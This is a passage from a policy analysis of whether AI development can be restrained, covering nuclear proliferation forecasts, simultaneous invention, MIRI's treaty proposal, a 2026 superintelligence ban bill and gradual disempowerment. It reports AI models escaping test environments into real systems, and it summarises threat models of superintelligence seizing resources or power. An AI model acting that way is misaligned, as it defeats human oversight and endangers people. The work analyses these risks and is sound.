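Dafoe nevertheless says that a great deal depends on the character and ideas of a few people at critical moments, which was one of his reasons for joining DeepMind. He reconciles this with the argument about competition by distinguishing timescales. Historians who study a single invention find choices and accidents, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody chose. AI is hard to place on one timescale or the other, because a process that might take a few years could have results that last for centuries.

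### Forecasts of nuclear proliferation

Mechanize's founders propose nuclear weapons as the real test of whether people can control technology, because no other technology can do what they do. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, up from four. The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* counts two unofficial new nuclear powers by 1975, Israel and India. With China, which tested a bomb in 1964, that made seven, and there are nine today.

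Later forecasts had the same fault. A 2004–05 survey of experts for Senator Richard Lugar suggested there would be up to seven new nuclear states by 2016. The only one was North Korea, which many analysts already counted as a nuclear state before its first test in 2006. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reviews forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and finds that most were too pessimistic. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) argues that American experts and officials shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of history that limited which futures they could imagine.

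These forecasts relied on something close to the premise that whoever holds back is replaced. They assumed that states able to build the bomb would have to, because their neighbours would. But Sweden abandoned its programme, South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Japan and Germany never built any. *Toward a More Proliferated World?*, a 2020 report by the think tanks CSIS and CNAS, attributes this restraint to treaties, penalties for states caught trying, and American promises to defend allies. An ally under American protection already had much of the security a bomb would provide. The report also gives reasons to doubt that the restraint will last.

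Kennedy's warning was partly conditional, since he made it while arguing for a test ban treaty that three of the four nuclear powers signed that summer. The warning may have helped prevent what it described. The forecasts failed partly because governments reacted to them, and a purely structural model leaves that reaction out.

However, the record doesn't refute Mechanize, because all the strongest military powers built the bomb and none has given it up. For most purposes the number of states with nuclear weapons matters, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, restraint by all but one developer would not be enough. Nuclear history is good evidence that a dangerous technology need not spread to everyone who could have it, but it gives much less reason to expect that no one will build it in the first place.

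### Simultaneous invention

Mechanize's founders also argue from cases in which different people invented nearly the same thing at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for very similar telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. They add that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained the model only two years later.

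Double inventions are strong evidence against great-actor accounts of invention. If Bell had died in 1875, people would probably still have had telephones by 1880. But Hall and Héroult were not independent in Cournot's sense, because they had read the same chemistry and served the same kind of market. Lists of double inventions also leave out things that people could have invented but didn't.

Drago gives a different kind of example, the peoples of Mesoamerica, who put wheels on toys but not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that wheelbarrows don't need any. *No True Scotland* collects more such cases from premodern societies and argues that more technological paths were open than people assume. Most of these societies had little contact with rivals who used the missing technology, so the cases fit Dafoe's theory quite well. They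 count against the stronger claim that all societies develop roughly the same things in the same order.

For AI, simultaneous invention mainly shows that one laboratory's refusal would not keep a discovery secret for long, but it does not show that every government would permit the discovery's use. Training a leading AI model now takes enormous data centres, which officials can find and inspect much more easily than an inventor's workshop.

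### Technologies that people restrained

Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although the technology has arguably been within reach for a generation. Barnett and colleagues accept this as a counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give any country an advantage. They dismiss nuclear power as a counterexample because coal and gas do the same job. By contrast, they say, the United States tried to control strong encryption in the 1990s by classing it as a munition and promoting a chip with a back door for the government, but the effort collapsed within five years.

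Their claim is then that nobody can stop a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Drago objects that this can't be tested, because its defenders can always say that any technology people gave up wasn't valuable enough. His objection is fair if they judge the value afterwards. But someone could test the claim by ranking technologies by how useful experts thought they were at the time, then checking which ones governments restrained. Nobody seems to have done this systematically.

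Biological weapons would be an interesting case in such a study. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, when American tests had suggested that they could kill over very large areas. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme in the 1970s, as the premise predicts. But the United States could hold back without being replaced, even though its rival cheated, because it had a substitute in nuclear weapons, which could deter an attack.

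Drago's own main example is solar and wind power, which governments subsidised for decades before either could compete with coal. People changed the course of a technology by making an alternative cheaper, without banning anything. Drago hopes that tools that assist workers could compete with full automation in the same way. The comparison is weak in one respect, because electricity customers get the same product from either source, while an employer who automates a job also saves the wage.

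Mechanize's own test can also count against its argument for inevitability. That argument is strongest if progress is very fast, which Erdil doubts. In the November debate he gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. If the advantage from AI builds up over decades, AI becomes a little more like cloning, and governments have more time to restrain it.

### The state and the labs in 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to become sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project he predicted to be under way by 2028 at the latest. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded this prediction "open" in mid-2026, because national-security involvement was growing but there was no project. No project had become public by early December. Aschenbrenner expected little action until a sudden rush, so the lack of a public project in 2026 is only weak evidence against his model.

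The clearest sign of a larger role for the state came in early December. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency wanted both companies to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, they said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

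This looks like a small part of what Aschenbrenner predicted, since an intelligence agency was treating a lab's research as a matter of national security. But the agency made a request rather than taking command. It also asked the companies to do less, while a government that feared losing a race above all else might have asked them to do more. The argument from simultaneous invention also came up again in cryptography, a field where the government has already lost once. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research because others could make the same discoveries elsewhere.

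China has also become more protective. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft is consistent with Aschenbrenner's prediction that Beijing would recognize AI's strategic value. But it exempts technology that is already public and lets foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. Beijing would probably restrict more if it thought a few months' lead would decide everything.

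The scorecard grades one of Aschenbrenner's other predictions as wrong. He expected open models to fade and American secrets to become a lasting advantage, but open Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones. A commenter replied that this gap is still large enough to keep the race urgent. Aschenbrenner thought a two-year lead would leave time for safety and a two-month lead would leave none. By that standard, a lead of three to six months is uncomfortably short.

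The most direct challenge to the premise comes from the companies themselves. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer think the strongest can be released safely. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. If holding back a product meant quickly losing to competitors, neither company should be willing to do it for long.

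But a company can keep a model from its customers and still use it for research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. It then gives up some revenue but stays in the race. Staff at both companies were debating this option, and Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Mechanize and Aschenbrenner make claims about development, so withheld releases are weak evidence about those claims. A company that stopped training stronger models while its rivals continued would be a much better test.

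## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: whether alarm can produce a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not expect AI companies to stop voluntarily. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls on governments to stop all of them together. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was studying the dangers of superintelligence before today's leading AI companies existed, and Soares is its president.

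The technical half of the book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that companies "grow" their models by letting a training process adjust billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this process to produce goals that nobody intended. They argue that a superintelligence would take the resources people need to live, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources.

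The social half is the claim that companies and states will build superintelligence by default, but that an international halt is possible if enough people change their minds. The two halves are separable, since someone could put the danger at only 10% and still want a treaty, or put it at 95% and think no treaty could work.

### The social premises

| Premise | What would have to change for it to fail | Model |
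|---|---|---|
| Companies will build superintelligence unless someone stops them | The rewards for being first | Structural |
| A government that understood the danger would not race | What leaders stand to gain by gambling | Structural |
| Enough leaders will understand before it is too late | The date of superintelligence, or of the change of mind | Trend-collision |
| The United States and China can agree and bring other states in | The leaders of two countries | Partly great-actor |

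Soares supports the first premise with a failed forecast. In a podcast interview, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), he recalls people assuring MIRI about ten years earlier that nobody would let an advanced AI onto the internet and that it would talk only to trained gatekeepers. Companies then connected their models to the internet as soon as they could.

The case for a treaty depends mostly on the second premise. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page in the book's online supplement, argues that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. On this view, the main obstacle is ignorance. Another page of the supplement, *Will elected officials recognize this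 as a real threat?*, lists American politicians of both parties who had begun to talk about superintelligence by the summer of 2025.

The third premise depends on timing, but Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date. Soares told Bateman that superintelligence could arrive that year or take ten years. A campaign that needs five years would succeed in only some of those futures, so readers can't tell from their argument how likely a treaty is to come in time.

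### Whether the two halves fit together

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reviewer with a background in social science and national security, calls the book's ending "a bit jarring". It compares the book's hopes for a treaty to those behind the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which outlawed war about a decade before the Second World War. It also points out that the book never mentions the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that failed in what the reviewer considers much better conditions. If competition is strong enough to make companies and states risk extinction, it seems odd to expect a treaty to restrain it.

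A simple model shows how both could be true. Suppose two states each decide whether to build superintelligence. A leader counts winning the race as a gain of *G*, a halt by both sides as 0 and extinction as a loss of *L*, and believes that superintelligence would kill everyone with probability *p*, whoever builds it. If the other state has stopped, building is worth

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

which is negative when *p* is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). If extinction is four times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 20%.

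If the other state is going to build anyway, stopping does not remove the danger and gives up the chance of winning. The leader then does better by building at any *p* short of certainty, assuming that a second builder adds no further risk. So when *p* is below the threshold, each state builds regardless of what the other does. When *p* is above the threshold, both building and both stopping are stable outcomes. The same incentives could sustain a race for years and later a treaty.

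The two halves of the book are therefore consistent, but the treaty needs more than alarm. Leaders on both sides must believe that the danger exceeds their own threshold and be confident that the other side has stopped. The book's supplement concedes that a state which saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of death might gamble. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate governments. In the model, it is enough only for a leader who considers extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Most people probably would, but a ruler who expected to lose power without AI might not.

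Yudkowsky and Soares also do not predict a treaty. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve the problem "or even try very hard". The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him calling anything short of an effective treaty "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The reviewer's charge of rosy optimism is a fair criticism of the book's claim that informed leaders would keep to a treaty, but a less fair one of Yudkowsky and Soares's view of how likely a treaty is.

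### From alarm to law

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how a public worry becomes law in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely separate streams. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections, the public mood and control of the legislature. A law becomes likely when a "policy window" opens and someone, usually an advocate with a proposal waiting, joins the three streams. In this report's terms, this is a trend-collision model, because a good proposal achieves nothing if the window closes before it is ready.

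In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the focusing events that can open these windows. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and comes to the attention of officials and the public at the same time. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Birkland found that events had less effect where no organised group was ready to use them.

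Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for such a moment. They say the political will for it does not exist yet, but they want a plan ready when leaders start looking for one. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, and could use sanctions or, in the end, force against a state that refused.

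This proposal becomes less effective the longer it takes to adopt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the 2025 limit would produce a model in 2028 that would have needed 27 times as much computing in 2025. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and lower limits are harder to police.

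An event can also push policy in an unwelcome direction. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of October 1957. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within a year, and the National Science Foundation's budget tripled by 1959, but the purpose was to speed up a race. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020) that a mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills over the following year in the American state where it happened. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun controls rose by 75%, so the effect of the alarm depended largely on which party was in power. A frightening AI incident in China could similarly persuade Washington either to negotiate or to go faster.

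In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a disaster would probably lead to a halt only if people were already worried about superintelligence. Work by Kingdon and Birkland supports them on the need to prepare. But their broader claim, that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", is too sweeping. Kraus objects that the claim would need a book of its own, and that job losses, scams or attacks might produce regulation well before superintelligence arrives.

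### Why shifts of opinion surprise people

Even if few people call for a halt today, more may be willing to support one. The economist Timur Kuran developed this idea to explain why almost nobody foresaw the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he distinguishes what people privately want from what they say in public. A person who dislikes a regime may still praise it, because open opposition is dangerous. Each person has a threshold, the share of others who must openly oppose the regime before that person will join them.

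The result can be a chain reaction like the one in Mark Granovetter's crowd, where a change in one person's threshold decides whether a hundred people riot. Kuran adds that nobody sees it coming because people have been hiding their views from pollsters, officials and one another. When a survey asked East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. People also reinterpret their own past once it is safe, which makes the revolution look inevitable afterwards.

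Soares describes AI in similar terms. He told Bateman that "everybody's alarmed and nobody wants to sound alarmist", and hoped for an "emperor has no clothes moment". In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he recalls dinners at which cautious campaigners brought up terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about AI improving itself and wiping everyone out. Yudkowsky and Soares have also planned a march in Washington that suits people with high thresholds. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, it will happen only if 100,000 people pledge to come, so nobody risks marching in a small crowd. At one point the website showed 1,056 pledges.

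Kuran's theory helps the book's case less than it first appears. It explains why a sudden shift is possible, but gives no way to tell a society close to one from a society where most people don't care. Alarm about AI has also been fairly open since at least 2023, when the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about extinction. And a treaty needs China as well as the United States. Even if many American officials spoke candidly, that would not lower anyone's threshold in the Chinese Communist Party unless it convinced them that the United States would really stop.

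### How long it has taken

The cases below are well known, and people remember successful campaigns better than ones that failed. The cases provide some evidence about how quickly alarm can produce a treaty, but very little about how often it does.

| Alarm | Binding rule | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months |
| End of the First World War, November 1918 | Washington Naval Treaty, February 1922 | 3 years |
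| Scientists' warning about ozone, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years |
| Debate on autonomous weapons, from 2013 | None by December 2026 | Over 13 years |

Soares's preferred precedent is the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the protocol 28 months later. It first required cuts of about half, and later amendments required a full phase-out. Every country has now joined. Soares says the ozone layer "healed", which is premature, but it is recovering and should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

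The incentives for the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. The American government estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring over $1 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country took part. The United States therefore had good reason to act alone. By contrast, Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused AI development, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* includes the objection that public disapproval rarely stops governments or companies when the rewards are large enough. The Montreal Protocol isn't evidence against this objection, because the rewards for making CFCs were small.

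The years between the world wars are closer to the AI case, since people feared that a technology their rivals also wanted would end civilisation. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes how widespread this fear was. The former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament in 1932 that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Alarm on this scale did produce agreements. The Washington Naval Treaty capped the great powers' battleships, which were expensive and hard to hide, and it held for over a decade until Japan withdrew. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 was much more ambitious. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), 63 nations used it to declare war illegal, but it had no means of enforcement.

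Governments never agreed to limit bombers, the weapon people feared most. In the same debate, Clement Attlee, later prime minister, pointed out that a country with its own airliners could always build an air force, so he wanted to put civil aviation under international control. A treaty on superintelligence faces a similar problem because the chips that run harmless AI products can also train dangerous AI, which is why MIRI's draft treaty requires so much inspection.

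A Palladium essay draws a different lesson, that people wait twenty or thirty years for a predicted apocalypse and then lose interest. That would give a treaty campaign limited time even if superintelligence comes late. But some of the essay's examples of failed predictions are cases where alarm worked. Rivers and city air became cleaner partly because rich countries made industry clean up in the 1970s, as the essay itself says.

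The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest recent case, and they are discouraging. Governments took up the subject at the UN in Geneva in 2013 and needed 13 years to reach the drafting stage. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and because the forum works by consensus, one major military power can hold up everyone else. Campaigners against landmines avoided this problem in 1996 by leaving the same forum, and had a treaty 14 months later without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on superintelligence could not leave out the United States and China, because they lead in AI.

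### Coxon's resignation and the bill to ban superintelligence

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

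This fits Kuran's account quite well, because one person's openness made it easier for others to speak. Two other Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, and within weeks staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed a ban on superintelligence. It fits Birkland's definition less well, because although the escapes revealed a possible harm, the resignation was a warning about the future. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that many people are still waiting for more evidence partly because the harms from current AI look so small beside the predicted ones.

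Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation the day after Coxon's posts. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act two weeks later, on September 23. By their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

- ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place
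- commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill's last provision comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. Opponents can argue that the bill's definition of superintelligence describes models people already use, because it covers systems that merely match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were ready but the politics were not. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause, and Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that technology executives were urging the UN to act. But Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress and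 that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. There were signs that the politics could change. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attended a conference on the issue, and possible 2028 presidential candidates were rushing to release AI plans.

Polls suggest that support is wide but shallow. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% said it should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. People easily agree with a statement like that when a pollster reads it out, but hardly anyone named AI when Gallup asked in 2025 about the country's most important problem. People can also be concerned about other harms from AI. Fortune mentions a poll showing growing worry about its effect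 on the environment, which could lead to limits on data centres without any treaty.

The bill had not become law by early December. It will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Only around 2% of bills become law in a typical Congress, so its failure so far is what one would expect if nothing changed, and is very weak evidence against the book.

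Scored forecasts of AI policy are scarce, but the book's story about Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, allows a rough check. In the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful regulations anywhere, which Kraus called unrealistic. The story begins in the near future, and by the autumn of 2026 companies were already testing their models and reporting escapes, California had a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Congress had a bill to ban superintelligence. The story was an illustration and not a forecast, but people reacted more than they do in the story. Its picture of the results was more accurate, since no treaty limited how powerful a model a company could train.

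## Slow loss of human influence: disempowerment and accumulating harms

Each argument so far has a decisive moment, such as a committee vote, a breakthrough by one competitor or a treaty that comes too late. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe without one. In this account, companies, governments and ordinary users hand work and decisions over to AI for sensible reasons, until people can no longer influence the institutions they live under. This could happen even if no AI rebels and every system does exactly what its owner asks.

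### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other, which they think may matter more, is that these institutions can't run without people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Ideas need people to notice them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its believers usually died out with them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

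AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest, but AI may eventually do almost all mental work more cheaply. A firm that insisted on human managers would then lose to competitors that didn't, and a state that insisted on human officers would fall behind its rivals. Mechanize and Aschenbrenner apply the same premise about competition to building AI, while Kulveit and colleagues apply it to using AI.

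Some researchers argue that when a healthy institution tries to rescue a failing one, the rescue can backfire. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the state for their money, and the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. The economy, culture and the state could therefore drift away from human interests together.

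In the milder outcome, people live comfortably, perhaps better than today, but have little say in how society is run. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", which would make it a case of lock-in, because people would need the influence they had lost in order to regain it.

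### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago, the critic of Mechanize, and Rudolf Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, has little financial reason to invest in its people by, for example, building schools. AI could weaken the incentive to invest in people more than oil does, because it could also replace the workers, officials and soldiers whom even an oil state needs, and it would not run out.

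In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold if AI companies came to provide a share of government revenue similar to oil's in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). Company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine expect human owners to stay in charge, at least for a while, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think power might pass to AI systems that nobody directs.

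The comparison with oil states fits some countries much better than others. A state can claim the oil in its territory, but the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Most other governments would lose income tax without gaining much from AI profits, which would leave them poor and still dependent on their citizens. Close competition between AI companies could also push prices down and leave little profit to tax, although governments could still tax the owners of land, energy and chips.

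### Several harms at once

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which lesser harms weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse. She illustrates the second type with a "perfect storm" in 2040. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and convincing fakes have made it hard to agree on facts. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust hampers recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

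Such harms could do more damage together than separately because each uses up some of society's capacity to deal with the others. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives the example of COVID-19, which at its peaks left Britain's health services with little capacity for anything else.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts gradual and accumulative loss of control in a single category, but the sorting test separates them. The arguments of Kulveit and colleagues and of Drago and Laine are structural, because new leaders would have the same incentives to replace people as the old ones, a five-year delay in AI would mostly postpone the result by five years, and only different incentives would prevent it. In Kasirzadeh's storm scenario, the outcome depends on timing. The same cyberattack in 2028, before trust and jobs had gone,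 might have caused a terrible month from which everyone recovered. Her argument is therefore mainly a trend-collision model, although the trends are not independent in Cournot's sense, since AI drives all of them and each makes the others worse. Better-protected power grids might prevent her catastrophe, but they would not address the structural problem of a state that no longer needs its citizens.

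### Oil and autocracy

Both structural arguments depend on the assumption that people keep their political voice because they can withhold something the powerful need. Oil states are the best-studied test of this assumption, because oil income makes a government less dependent on taxpayers.

The best-known study against an oil curse is *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo. Earlier researchers had mostly compared countries with one another over a few decades, which can miss an older reason why a country is both oil-rich and autocratic. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, with some data going back to 1800, to see whether they became more autocratic as they relied more on resources. They found no such link, and in many of their tests greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy.

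Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profits. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Haber and Menaldo had counted 45 of 53 resource-reliant states as unharmed, largely because most had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy. The timing supports the assumption about leverage, since oil began to hold back democracy only once its profits funded governments.

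If leverage matters, democracy should also recover when oil production falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in many countries anyway, so that figure exaggerates the effect. But 15 years after the peak, their democracy scores were still about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the general trend would imply. Government revenue fell, and protests for democracy increased. Something else that happened around the same time as the peaks might explain the change, and these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

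Not everyone accepts that there is a resource curse. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) finds no robust long-run effect of oil on several measures of democracy. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combines the results of many studies and finds a negative link overall, but one that varies considerably by region. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) concludes that oil makes autocracies last longer, and that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico has successfully become a democracy since 1960. Ross finds no such consistent pattern for other minerals, which weakens one of Drago and Laine's examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo. That country's $24 trillion of minerals are also still in the ground, where they earn its government nothing.

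The evidence that oil damages existing democracies, which is the relevant question for the United States, is much weaker. Ross describes the results as mixed, with some researchers finding that oil makes democracies more stable and others finding no effect. In *Oil discoveries and democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti report no significant change in countries such as India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic before their discoveries peaked. Nearly all the other countries they studied became less democratic than they would otherwise have been. So a government with its own income seems able to keep denying people political influence, but it is far less clear that it can take that influence away once people are using it. Even Norway is an incomplete test, since its government still needs workers, police and soldiers.

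Autocrats who don't need their people's taxes may still provide for them to prevent revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had oil and gas income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion and spent heavily on public services, even though Omanis had little economic leverage.

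### Armies, labour and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues also rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that rulers who needed money and men for war had to bargain with the people who supplied them. Some extensions of the vote fit this argument well. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 and 20 who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam.

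But conscription did not always bring political rights. Prussia had it from 1814 and still gave richer men more voting power until 1918. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906.

The statistical evidence about unrest is better. The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote when revolutions broke out in other countries. Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied the Swing Riots of 1830, in which English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. In the election of 1831, parliamentary reformers did better in places near the riots, which helped the Great Reform Act to pass the following year. The Act mostly gave the vote to middle-class men, and the labourers did not get it.

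Being needed for their labour also does not guarantee people political influence. Slave owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved. Southern farms still needed Black workers after the Civil War, but new voting rules in Louisiana cut the number of registered Black voters from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. People have leverage only if they can refuse to work or obey without being crushed. AI surveillance and policing could therefore weaken people politically even while employers still need their labour.

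Political rights can, however, outlast the leverage that helped to win them. The United States ended the draft in 1973, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Few pensioners work and hardly any could fight, but politicians court them because they turn out to vote. In both cases, the state still needed other citizens' labour and taxes, and taking away one group's vote would probably have alarmed them. AI might weaken nearly everyone's leverage at once, which has no historical precedent.

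### Jedlička's critique

If people still have leverage while AI spreads, they may use it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (August 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for neglecting this possibility. He says that in their accounts, feedback loops only make the danger worse, so society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition.

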